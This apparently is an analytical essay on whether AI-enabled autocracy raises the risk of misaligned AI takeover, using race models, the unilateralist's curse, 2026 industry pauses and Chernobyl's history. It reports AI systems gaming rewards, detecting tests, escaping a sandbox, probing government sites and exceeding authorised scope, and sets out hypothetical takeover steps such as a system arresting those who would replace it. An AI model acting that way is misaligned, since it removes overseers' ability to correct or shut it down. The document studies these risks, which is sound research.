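# Whether AI-enabled autocracy raises the risk of misaligned AI takeover

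## What the question asks and how a takeover breaks into steps

The basic argument that AI-enabled autocracy raises the risk of an AI takeover is that a ruler who replaces people with AI systems removes the people who could have stopped those systems. Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) points out that states rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains the worst abuses of power. Large projects have also needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration* by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and each of them could have objected, leaked or walked out. Sufficiently capable AI would let a small group do comparable work without them.

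Most writing on this subject treats the ruler as the danger, but some writers worry about the AI systems he would depend on. The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern through fear and loyalty, and he argues that neither works on AI agents, because nobody can jail them and any loyalty they show is simulated. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thinks that algorithms could take power more easily in an authoritarian regime than in a democratic one. Veitch probably understates the tools a ruler would have. An operator can switch an AI system off, test it and retrain it, which gives a ruler more control over it than he has over a human officer. Veitch is also just as pessimistic about democracies, so his argument does not by itself show that autocracies run the greater risk.

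There is also a serious argument that concentrated power could lower the risk of takeover, because a sole AI developer would be under less pressure to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrated power would, on balance, raise or lower the other risks from AI, including takeover.

### The terms

An AI-enabled autocracy is a state in which one person or a very small group rules and AI systems do most of the coercive and administrative work that officials, police and soldiers used to do. For example, a president and a few dozen aides might oversee AI systems that fly the drones, read the mail and assess the taxes. No present-day state fits this description. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe something close to it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where AI "aligned with the commands of the dictator" performs the key functions of the state.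 The question here is what happens if the AI is not aligned with those commands.

The definition describes a type of regime. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems in six countries including the Netherlands and Russia, distinguishes authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which technology can support under any government. A democracy that scans faces at protests has adopted an authoritarian practice but has not become an AI-enabled autocracy, because its courts and voters can still stop the scanning.

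In a pluralistic society, courts, legislatures, firms, media, armed services and voters hold power independently of one another. For example, a judge can cancel the interior ministry's AI contract, and the minister cannot dismiss the judge. The judge is an independent check, meaning a person or body that can notice, refuse or stop an action without the ruler's permission.

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it was built to follow, such as the tax office for a system that screens tax returns. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its principal did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms.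 People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not threaten the government. It would begin to do so if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted attempts to take it off the grid. Carlsmith calls such behaviour misaligned power-seeking.

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over a state or the world against the intentions of every human principal. For example, the systems running a country's army and communications might keep issuing orders in the president's name after he has tried to shut them down, with nobody else able to shut them down either.

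### What "concentration" refers to

Writers on AI and power use "concentration" for at least three situations: one ruler holds all political authority, one company supplies all the AI, or very few people stand between a decision and its execution because machines have replaced the others in the chain of command.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, covers all of these. It uses "unitary leadership" for a head of state who no longer needs a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and "human redundancy" for a population whose labour and cooperation no longer matter to those in charge. It treats supply separately, and supply is already concentrated. Nvidia chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

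Sole rule, a short chain of command and dependence on one AI supplier can each occur without the others. Stalin had sole authority but governed through millions of officials, soldiers and informers, any of whom could in principle have delayed carrying out his orders. An elected government could buy all its AI from one firm and still answer to a parliament. The question about autocracy and takeover concerns the first two, because they determine whether anyone is in a position to refuse. Dependence on one supplier is a separate hazard, since a hidden fault in a widely sold model would affect dictatorships and democracies alike.

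### Takeover by AI and takeover by means of AI

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) reserves the term "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power themselves, and sets aside cases in which a group of people seizes power with the help of AI. A ruler who uses AI to crush his opponents would therefore not count. The paper distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people and make them act as they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a flourishing life, for example because they lack food, shelter or social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a species loses its influence over the course of civilisation.

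A human tyrant with AI police can inflict something very like domination and incapacitation on nearly everyone in his country. But he cannot cause disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, because Bales counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence. So a takeover is the AI's own if no human's intentions still determine what the state does. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a compatible point in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where they describe control as relative to who holds it and at what level. The subjects of an AI-enabled autocracy have already lost control of their government, but the ruler has not. A misaligned takeover would remove his control too.

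How likely a takeover is and how bad it would be are separate questions. Bales notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic human control. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense also concerns the whole species, whereas a misaligned takeover as defined above may be confined to one country, in which case people elsewhere keep their influence and perhaps some means of intervening.

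An AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group seizes power with AI in place of human supporters, also counts as a human takeover rather than an AI takeover. However, one kind of takeover may make the other easier.

### Why capable AI might be misaligned

One reason to expect misalignment is the way developers train AI. They reward a system for behaviour that looks right, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Systems also find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that existing systems knowingly break rules to earn reward, citing among other things the investigations into the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. They add that frontier systems can often tell when somebody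 is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes a clean test result harder to trust. Money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek such power.

The strength of this argument is disputed. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. Rose Hadshar concluded in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) that extreme confidence was hard to justify in either direction. Incidents since then are better evidence that AI breaks rules to pursue narrow aims than that it seeks political control. But much of this uncertainty doesn't affect a comparison between two kinds of society. If misalignment is rare, it is rare under both a dictator and a parliament, unless one of them is better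 at avoiding it.

### Five steps

Concentrated power is not a catastrophe on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion of AI is automatically safe, and that any account of permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For a takeover that begins inside a state, that explanation has five parts.

1. *A misaligned system is at work in the state.* Suppose an interior ministry installs an AI system to rank security threats, and training has left it with the goal of keeping its own reports in use, whether or not they are accurate. The ministry's care in choosing and testing the system matters here, and so does the temptation to install it early.
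2. *Nobody who could act notices in time.* The rankings begin to favour threats that only the system can track. An auditor, a journalist, a rival agency or the minister might spot the pattern. A clerk who spots it but dares not tell anyone does not count.
3. *The system gains authority.* The minister lets it assign officers and approve arrests, because it seems to work, or because it has misled him about the alternatives.
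4. *People or machines carry out its orders.* The system now orders the arrest of the engineers who propose to replace it. Police officers might balk at this. Automated units would have to contain some safeguard that did the balking for them.
5. *Nobody reverses the result.* Courts, a rebellious army, voters or a foreign power might still undo what has happened, provided they exist and have the means.

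Carlsmith's report is the best-known precedent for this kind of breakdown. His argument has six premises, from the feasibility of building powerful AI agents to the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied these to get a probability of about 5% that all six hold by 2070. He later raised the overall figure to more than 10%. His premises are about the world as a whole, and he explicitly leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong humans. The five steps above follow one AI system through one state, so a reader can ask at each step what difference the form of government makes.

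### The product and a worked example

The probability that all five steps occur is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

where P(2 | 1) means the probability of step 2 given that step 1 has happened, and so on along the line. The example below uses invented numbers. They show how the arithmetic behaves and carry no evidence about real states.

| Step | Pluralistic society | AI-enabled autocracy |
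|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system is at work in the state | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Nobody who could act notices in time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The system gains authority | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| People or machines carry out its orders | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Nobody reverses the result | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All five | about 1.1% | about 10.8% |

In the example, the autocracy starts with an advantage because its ruler is a little more careful about what he installs. It still ends up with more than nine times the pluralistic society's risk, although none of the later gaps is enormous by itself. The largest is in obedience, where 0.8 against 0.3 is a factor of about 2.7. Even if the autocracy's soldiers and machines were only as obedient as the pluralistic society's, its total risk would still be about 4%.

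To match the pluralistic society's 1.1% risk through caution alone, the ruler would have to cut the chance that a misaligned system is at work from 0.4 to about 0.04. The four later probabilities multiply to about 0.27 in the autocracy, and 0.042 × 0.27 is about 1.1%. A tenfold improvement in the safety of what a government installs is conceivable, particularly if the ruler can wait, but it is demanding, and each check he removes at a later step increases the improvement required.

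The comparison also depends on whether the figures are for a single AI system or for all the systems in a society. If they are for a single system, and the pluralistic society has ten systems in separate hands, each with an independent 1.1% chance of success, then the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10.7%, nearly the same as the autocrat's figure. This argument in defense of concentrated rule is weaker if the ten systems would get in one another's way, or if the ruler runs ten systems of his own.

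Carlsmith lists several problems with estimates like these. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability, since few people will assign 0.99 to any step. Takeover can also happen by a route that skips a step, such as an open attack by AI systems that everyone notices and nobody can stop, so the product of the steps' probabilities is a lower bound on the total risk.

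The steps are not independent in practice. The formula accounts for this by making each probability conditional on the steps before it, but someone filling in the table from intuition may overlook it. A system subtle enough to escape notice is probably also good at winning authority. One habit of government can also change several probabilities at once. If a ruler punishes people who bring him bad news, engineers will hide faults before a system goes into service, officials will keep quiet about what it does afterwards, and anyone who might have organised a recovery will learn of the problem late. Similarly, a ruler who distrusts AI enough to keep human officers in command of his army makes it less likely that a misaligned system is at work there and more likely that someone refuses its orders, though his state is then less of an AI-enabled autocracy.

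## Whether a single ruler can develop AI more cautiously

The best argument for concentrated rule concerns the first of the five steps, in which the state adopts a misaligned system. A developer facing competition has a reason to release a system before testing it properly, because a competitor may release one first. A ruler without competitors can wait, put the country's best engineers on safety, keep the systems in a few well-guarded buildings, and forbid everyone else to build anything similar. If misalignment comes mostly from haste, a patient dictator could be safer than a dozen conscientious companies, and the checks he has removed at the later steps would hardly matter.

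### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this intuition mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

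The model also measures how much the teams mind losing, which the paper calls enmity, e. A team gets 1 from building a working AI itself, 0 from a disaster, and 1 − e from a rival's working AI. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But the cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en).

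With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005 and loses 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002 in expected safety. The cut benefits the team as long as s × 0.005 is more than 0.002, where s is its safety level. Every team therefore keeps cutting until s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%. With two teams, the loss is 0.005, so no cut is worthwhile and both teams take full precautions.

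The paper also covers teams that know only their own skill, x, and teams that know everyone's skill. In the second case, the leading team always wins, and its safety level, which cannot exceed 1, depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, small μ | Chance of disaster, larger μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
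| Their own skill | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Everyone's skill | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) |

With μ = 2 the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
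| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

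More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows where it stands relative to the others. A team that learns it is behind has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close. This is a disadvantage for pluralistic societies, where developers learn about one another's progress through published results and poached staff.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. They do not analyse a lone team, and their formulas assume a rival, so they do not apply when n = 1. But their reasoning extends to that case. A lone team wins whatever it does, so cutting safety gains it nothing and still makes its AI more dangerous. It would therefore choose full safety precautions (s = 1). Sole rule would remove the pressure to cut corners completely, which is the most favourable result its defenders could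 hope for.

The model assumes that any developer willing to go slowly can achieve full safety. If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, a lone developer can take every precaution it knows of and still build a misaligned one. Its advantage is having more time to learn how to align such a system. A commenter in the online discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need a certain amount of safety for their systems to be useful at all. If so, racing teams are less reckless than the model predicts, and the lone team's advantage is smaller.

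### Ten chances to make the same mistake

A race happens only if teams want to win, but having many actors who can each act alone is a problem even when they all want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows this with an example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge it a bad idea, but the planet cools because one judges it a good idea and sprays. Each country's estimate contains some random error, and the country that overestimates the benefits most is the one that acts.

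If each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten developers who each have a 5% chance of a reckless deployment, that probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is eight times the risk from a single developer with the same judgement. In the previous section's worked example, the ruler matched the pluralistic society's overall risk only if a misaligned system was about twelve times less likely to be at work in his state (0.04 against 0.5). Avoiding the unilateralist's curse would provide most of that reduction, and avoiding the race might provide the rest.

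The best reply comes from the same paper, where Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that lets the tallest person able to act decide for everyone. This removes the curse, because only one person's errors count, but it does not correct that person's errors. A majority vote removes the curse and also corrects individual mistakes. If three people vote and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% for a single ruler. Real committees do worse because their members read the same briefings and share the same prejudices, and if the members are afraid of the chairman, the committee may do no better than the chairman alone.

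It also matters whether each of the many actors in a society can start an AI project or can block one. If a deployment needed approval from both a regulator and a court, and each was independently wrong 5% of the time, both would wrongly approve it 0.25% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a single mistaken member can then block a good proposal, as vetoes in the UN Security Council show. That drawback seems acceptable for a deployment that might be irreversible. But pluralistic societies have so far mostly let AI developers start projects on their own.

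A more general objection is that unilateral action has often been good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. An engineer who publishes evidence that a system is unsafe also acts unilaterally, and a ruler who can prevent every unauthorised launch can probably prevent such publication too.

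### The races a ruler does not end

Seizing control at home does not remove foreign competitors. Suppose five companies with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) give way to two states, each of which would regard the other's victory as a disaster (e = 1). In the model, with μ = 2, the risk falls from 45% to 42% if everyone's skill is known, from 44% to 33% if teams know only their own skill, and from 20% to zero if they know no team's skill, not even their own. The benefit of unification therefore depends heavily on how hostile the states are to each other and how well they spy on each other.

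Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses a real proposal of this kind, to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) into one project. Forethought expects this to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could have slowed separate companies anyway. Companies also compete on safety to some extent, by looking for faults in one another's systems and publishing safety research to appear responsible.

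Its analysis of the race with China is less favorable to merging. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has time to stop and test. But China might respond by merging its own efforts or blockading Taiwan, and a single project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause later, even with a comfortable lead. This last point seems to me the most important for a dictator, because beating a foreign enemy is often how he justifies having so much power.

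Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would not reduce the risk of AI takeover much and would be bad on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it says it could easily be wrong. It puts the risk from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field do. Someone with a higher estimate might reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce that risk. The proposed project would also be inside a democracy, with courts and a legislature around it. An autocrat's project would have the same advantages in a race but fewer people watching it.

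A ruler may also hurry because of enemies at home. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that leaders have an immediate interest in replacing staff with AI systems that obey them. As an invented example, suppose a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup in the coming year, which an AI-run guard force would cut to 2%. Another year of testing would reduce the chance that the guard is misaligned from 6% to 1%. Waiting would leave his coup risk 8 percentage points higher and lower the misalignment risk by only 5 points, so he installs the guard now. Any ruler with dangerous generals faces some version of this choice. If he would rather risk a disaster than be hanged, his enmity towards them may even exceed 1 in the race model, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their paper.

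Once an AI guard is in place and the generals have retired, a ruler can take his time with the next system, but by then he is already protected by one that was tested hastily.

### Poor judgement with nobody to overrule it

A ruler has a motive for caution that a company's shareholders lack, because an AI takeover would end his control of the state. This gives him good reason to guard against misalignment if he believes the danger is real. Some rulers will, and a state led by one of them could be more careful than any democracy. But no regulator, court or election could correct a ruler who dismisses the danger or trusts his own ability to spot a misaligned AI.

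Extra time is also less useful to a ruler nobody argues with. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's view that deciding how to respond to the Cuban missile crisis within twenty-four hours would have been far riskier. The extra days helped because President Kennedy spent them with advisers who disagreed with one another, some of whom initially wanted air strikes. A ruler can take as many days as he likes but may hear no disagreement in that time.

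Centralisation also makes it harder to find mistakes by technical means. Forethought's coup researchers acknowledge that a single national AI project would reduce racing, allow more spending on safety, and make it harder for foreign spies or the AI systems themselves to copy the models out of the project. But they worry that secret loyalties could go undetected, because nobody outside the project would know enough to check its systems, and the project's own checks would rely on AI that might share the same loyalty. Several projects with similar abilities could have their systems monitor one another in sensitive roles. With a single supplier, any secret loyalty or security flaw would be present in every system that the government and army use.

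Their argument is about people who deliberately plant loyalties, but it applies equally to a misaligned goal that nobody intended. A lone developer is likely to make fewer mistakes of this kind than ten hurried ones. But when it does make one, the flawed system is in use everywhere, and nobody has an independent system that could find the mistake. I therefore expect sole development to make the first step, a misaligned goal arising, less likely and the second step, nobody noticing in time, more likely.

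### The pauses of 2026

Several American companies had to decide in 2026 whether to slow down while close rivals carried on, which makes the year a rough test of the race model. In February Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This is close to the formula s = Δ/e, in which the leader's precautions depend on its lead and fall to zero when it has no lead.

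OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months after its agents probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

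By then people were publicly campaigning for a slower pace. A letter had called for preparations to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development of the most advanced systems if necessary. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the Hugging Face attack had since made many people far more alarmed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

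*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the president had rejected other guardrails. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary and has no legal force (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump is not a sole ruler, and his opinion is only one case. But if a central authority had been able to order every American laboratory to slow down at once, it would have answered to a president who did not want them to slow down.

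On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is the clearest case of caution without an accident, since he said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also said that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller internal research continued, so the delay set the company back by somewhat less than six weeks.

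Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He also ruled out a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Foreign competition thus influences the reasoning of one of the industry's most safety-minded executives. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so a useful pause would need laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify that the others had.

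Some evidence suggests that rivals did not stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post and not a strong source, states that Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The pressure is also growing. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

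I think the events of 2026 partly support the race model. Companies did slow down under competition, which a simple version of the model would not predict for firms with almost no lead. Customers, employees, investors and the fear of regulation all seem to give companies some reason to be cautious. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price movement is weak evidence. But the pauses lasted only weeks. Anthropic's delay, the one that was not a response to an accident, was already long for a race in which leads rarely exceed a few months, and a much longer delay could have let rivals overtake it. If making advanced AI safe takes an extra two years, nothing that happened that year suggests that a competing company would wait that long, but a secure ruler with no foreign rival might.

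Amodei also argues that Anthropic's example pulls others towards better practices. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to set that example, which encourages others to race too, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

A democracy can impose a common pace by passing a law. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, independent evaluators inside each company, and power to block models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards. According to Freedom Bunker, he also wants a newly trained frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before it may help build its successor, whereas Anthropic's own rule is 14 days. The post also reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, that the plan is careful about aligning AI but ignores the alignment of the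 officials who could switch it off. The objection is fair, but it applies much more strongly to a dictator, who could switch AI off without answering to any court. As of early December, the essay's principles were proposals for Congress, and competition with other countries would limit how far any American law could slow development.

### What China requires

China is the closest thing to a real test of whether an authoritarian government uses its power to make developers careful. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and algorithm registration for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The rules largely concern content, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt systems not offered to the public, so they would not cover an unreleased model that broke out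 of its test environment, like the one behind OpenAI's August pause.

Chinese officials have also addressed loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024. It lists the risk that AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans, and the 2025 version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. China is an imperfect example of a single ruler developing AI, because its developers compete with one another and with American ones, and its government has no monopoly. The government could probably halt every AI laboratory in China faster than Washington could halt those in the United States. But its binding rules of 2023 dealt first with threats to its own authority, as one would expect if it worried more about its citizens than about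 AI.

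## Accident records of technical organisations under authoritarian and democratic rule

No government has run advanced AI for long enough to show whether autocracies supervise it worse than democracies do. The closest evidence is the accident records of the reactors, dams, airlines and mines that both kinds of government have run for decades. These records bear mainly on the first two of the five steps, which are whether a faulty system goes into service and whether anyone who could act notices in time.

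### Chernobyl's known defects

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. That August a Soviet delegation told experts in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of rule violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers found this plausible. Their later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to an industry that had known about its defects.

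The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which water cooled the fuel and graphite blocks kept the chain reaction going. The water also absorbed neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction from one atom to the next. When water boiled into steam it absorbed fewer of them, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. According to the design documents, boiling would slow the reaction, which was true of fresh fuel. But in a core that had been in use for some time, losing all the water would have added four to five times the reactivity at which a reactor's power starts to multiply within a fraction of a second. Engineers had been measuring the effect since 1973, when the first RBMK started up at Leningrad. A Soviet commission found in a 1991 report, reprinted by the IAEA, that the designers had foreseen the effect and accepted it because burning the fuel for longer was more economical.

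The control rods, which absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down when they drop into the core, also had a defect. Each had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed that water aside and briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore raise the reactor's power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

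Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get approval for it. The designers of Chernobyl's later reactors listed none, so nobody worked out how to compensate for the departures. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was not independent, because it was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

### Leningrad and Ignalina

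There were signs of both defects before 1986. In 1975 an accident damaged the core of Leningrad's first reactor. The authorities then required operators to shut down a reactor if it had fewer than the equivalent of 15 control rods in the core, and to get the chief engineer's permission to go below 26. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at his plant and others thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the accident and had reason to shift the blame, but the IAEA's advisers agreed that the operators did not know the rule's real importance. With few rods in the core, the steam effect was far stronger and the emergency shutdown could do harm. Nobody had told Chernobyl's operating staff what had happened at Leningrad or why.

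In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, saw the rod defect. The reaction strengthened when they lowered individual rods from the top position, according to a February 1984 letter from the reactor's design institute, translated by the website Forgotten Chernobyl. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised design changes, but he never made them, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Apparently many people in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

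Secrecy is therefore only part of the explanation. A blog post, *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, quotes a book's count of at least thirteen serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl, all hidden even from the industry's own managers and operators. Such secrecy fits Leningrad fairly well. But at Ignalina the warning went out, and nobody with the power to insist on a repair did so.

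### The accident and the repairs

Chernobyl's fourth reactor started up before the end of 1983 to meet a production deadline, and its managers skipped some commissioning tests, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down.

The Chernobyl operators planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat. After about 11 hours at half power, the output collapsed to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear, and they could raise it only to 200. They changed the plan on the spot and ran the test at that level, with nearly all the control rods out of the core. The computer that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, so they probably did not know how far below the minimum margin they were. When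 the test began, the pumps slowed and more water turned to steam. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms registered a runaway rise in power.

Experts still disagree about whether steam or the control rods started the runaway reaction. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably decisive, but they considered it more important that people had known of such a defect for years without fixing it. They continued to criticise the operators, above all for improvising a new test when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for.

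By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government's commission had identified some of the Chernobyl reactor's design defects, but the Soviet delegation left them out of its account in Vienna two months later. Western analysts then worked out the control rod effect independently, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen also endorsed the story of operator error, while assuring people at home that their own reactors were different.

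After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities told the IAEA that they had put up to 90 extra absorbers in each core, fitted better control rods, cut the time for full rod insertion to 12 seconds, and added a separate fast shutdown system that worked in under 2.5 seconds. They also banned steady operation below 700 megawatts and put the rod margin on a display in the control room. Most of these measures needed no new science, and engineers had thought some of them necessary before the accident.

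The IAEA's advisers traced the Chernobyl accident to a poor "safety culture", their 1986 term for the attitudes and practices that put safety first, which they thought depended mainly on managers. They found safety culture lacking in the design institutes and the regulator as well as at the plant. They also wrote that a regulator needs independence, resources and enforcement powers to withstand pressure for production, and that the Soviet regulator did not have enough of any of these. This is good evidence that the lack of independent checks contributed to the accident. It is weaker evidence about dictatorship in general, because the Soviet Union was also poorer than its rivals and had chosen a reactor type that its own planners rated worst of three on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries picked it because the equipment was easier to get.

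### Kyshtym and Banqiao

The cooling failed in a tank of radioactive waste at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the waste exploded on 29 September 1957. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the following months and years without explaining why, and the government admitted the accident only in 1989. The accident was named the Kyshtym disaster after a nearby town because the plant's own town did not appear on maps.

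Less than two weeks later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, and the public could not read it until 1988. But the British authorities announced the fire and stopped the sale of milk from nearby farms. The two governments were about equally slow to explain the causes of their accidents, but people living near Windscale learned much sooner that they were at risk.

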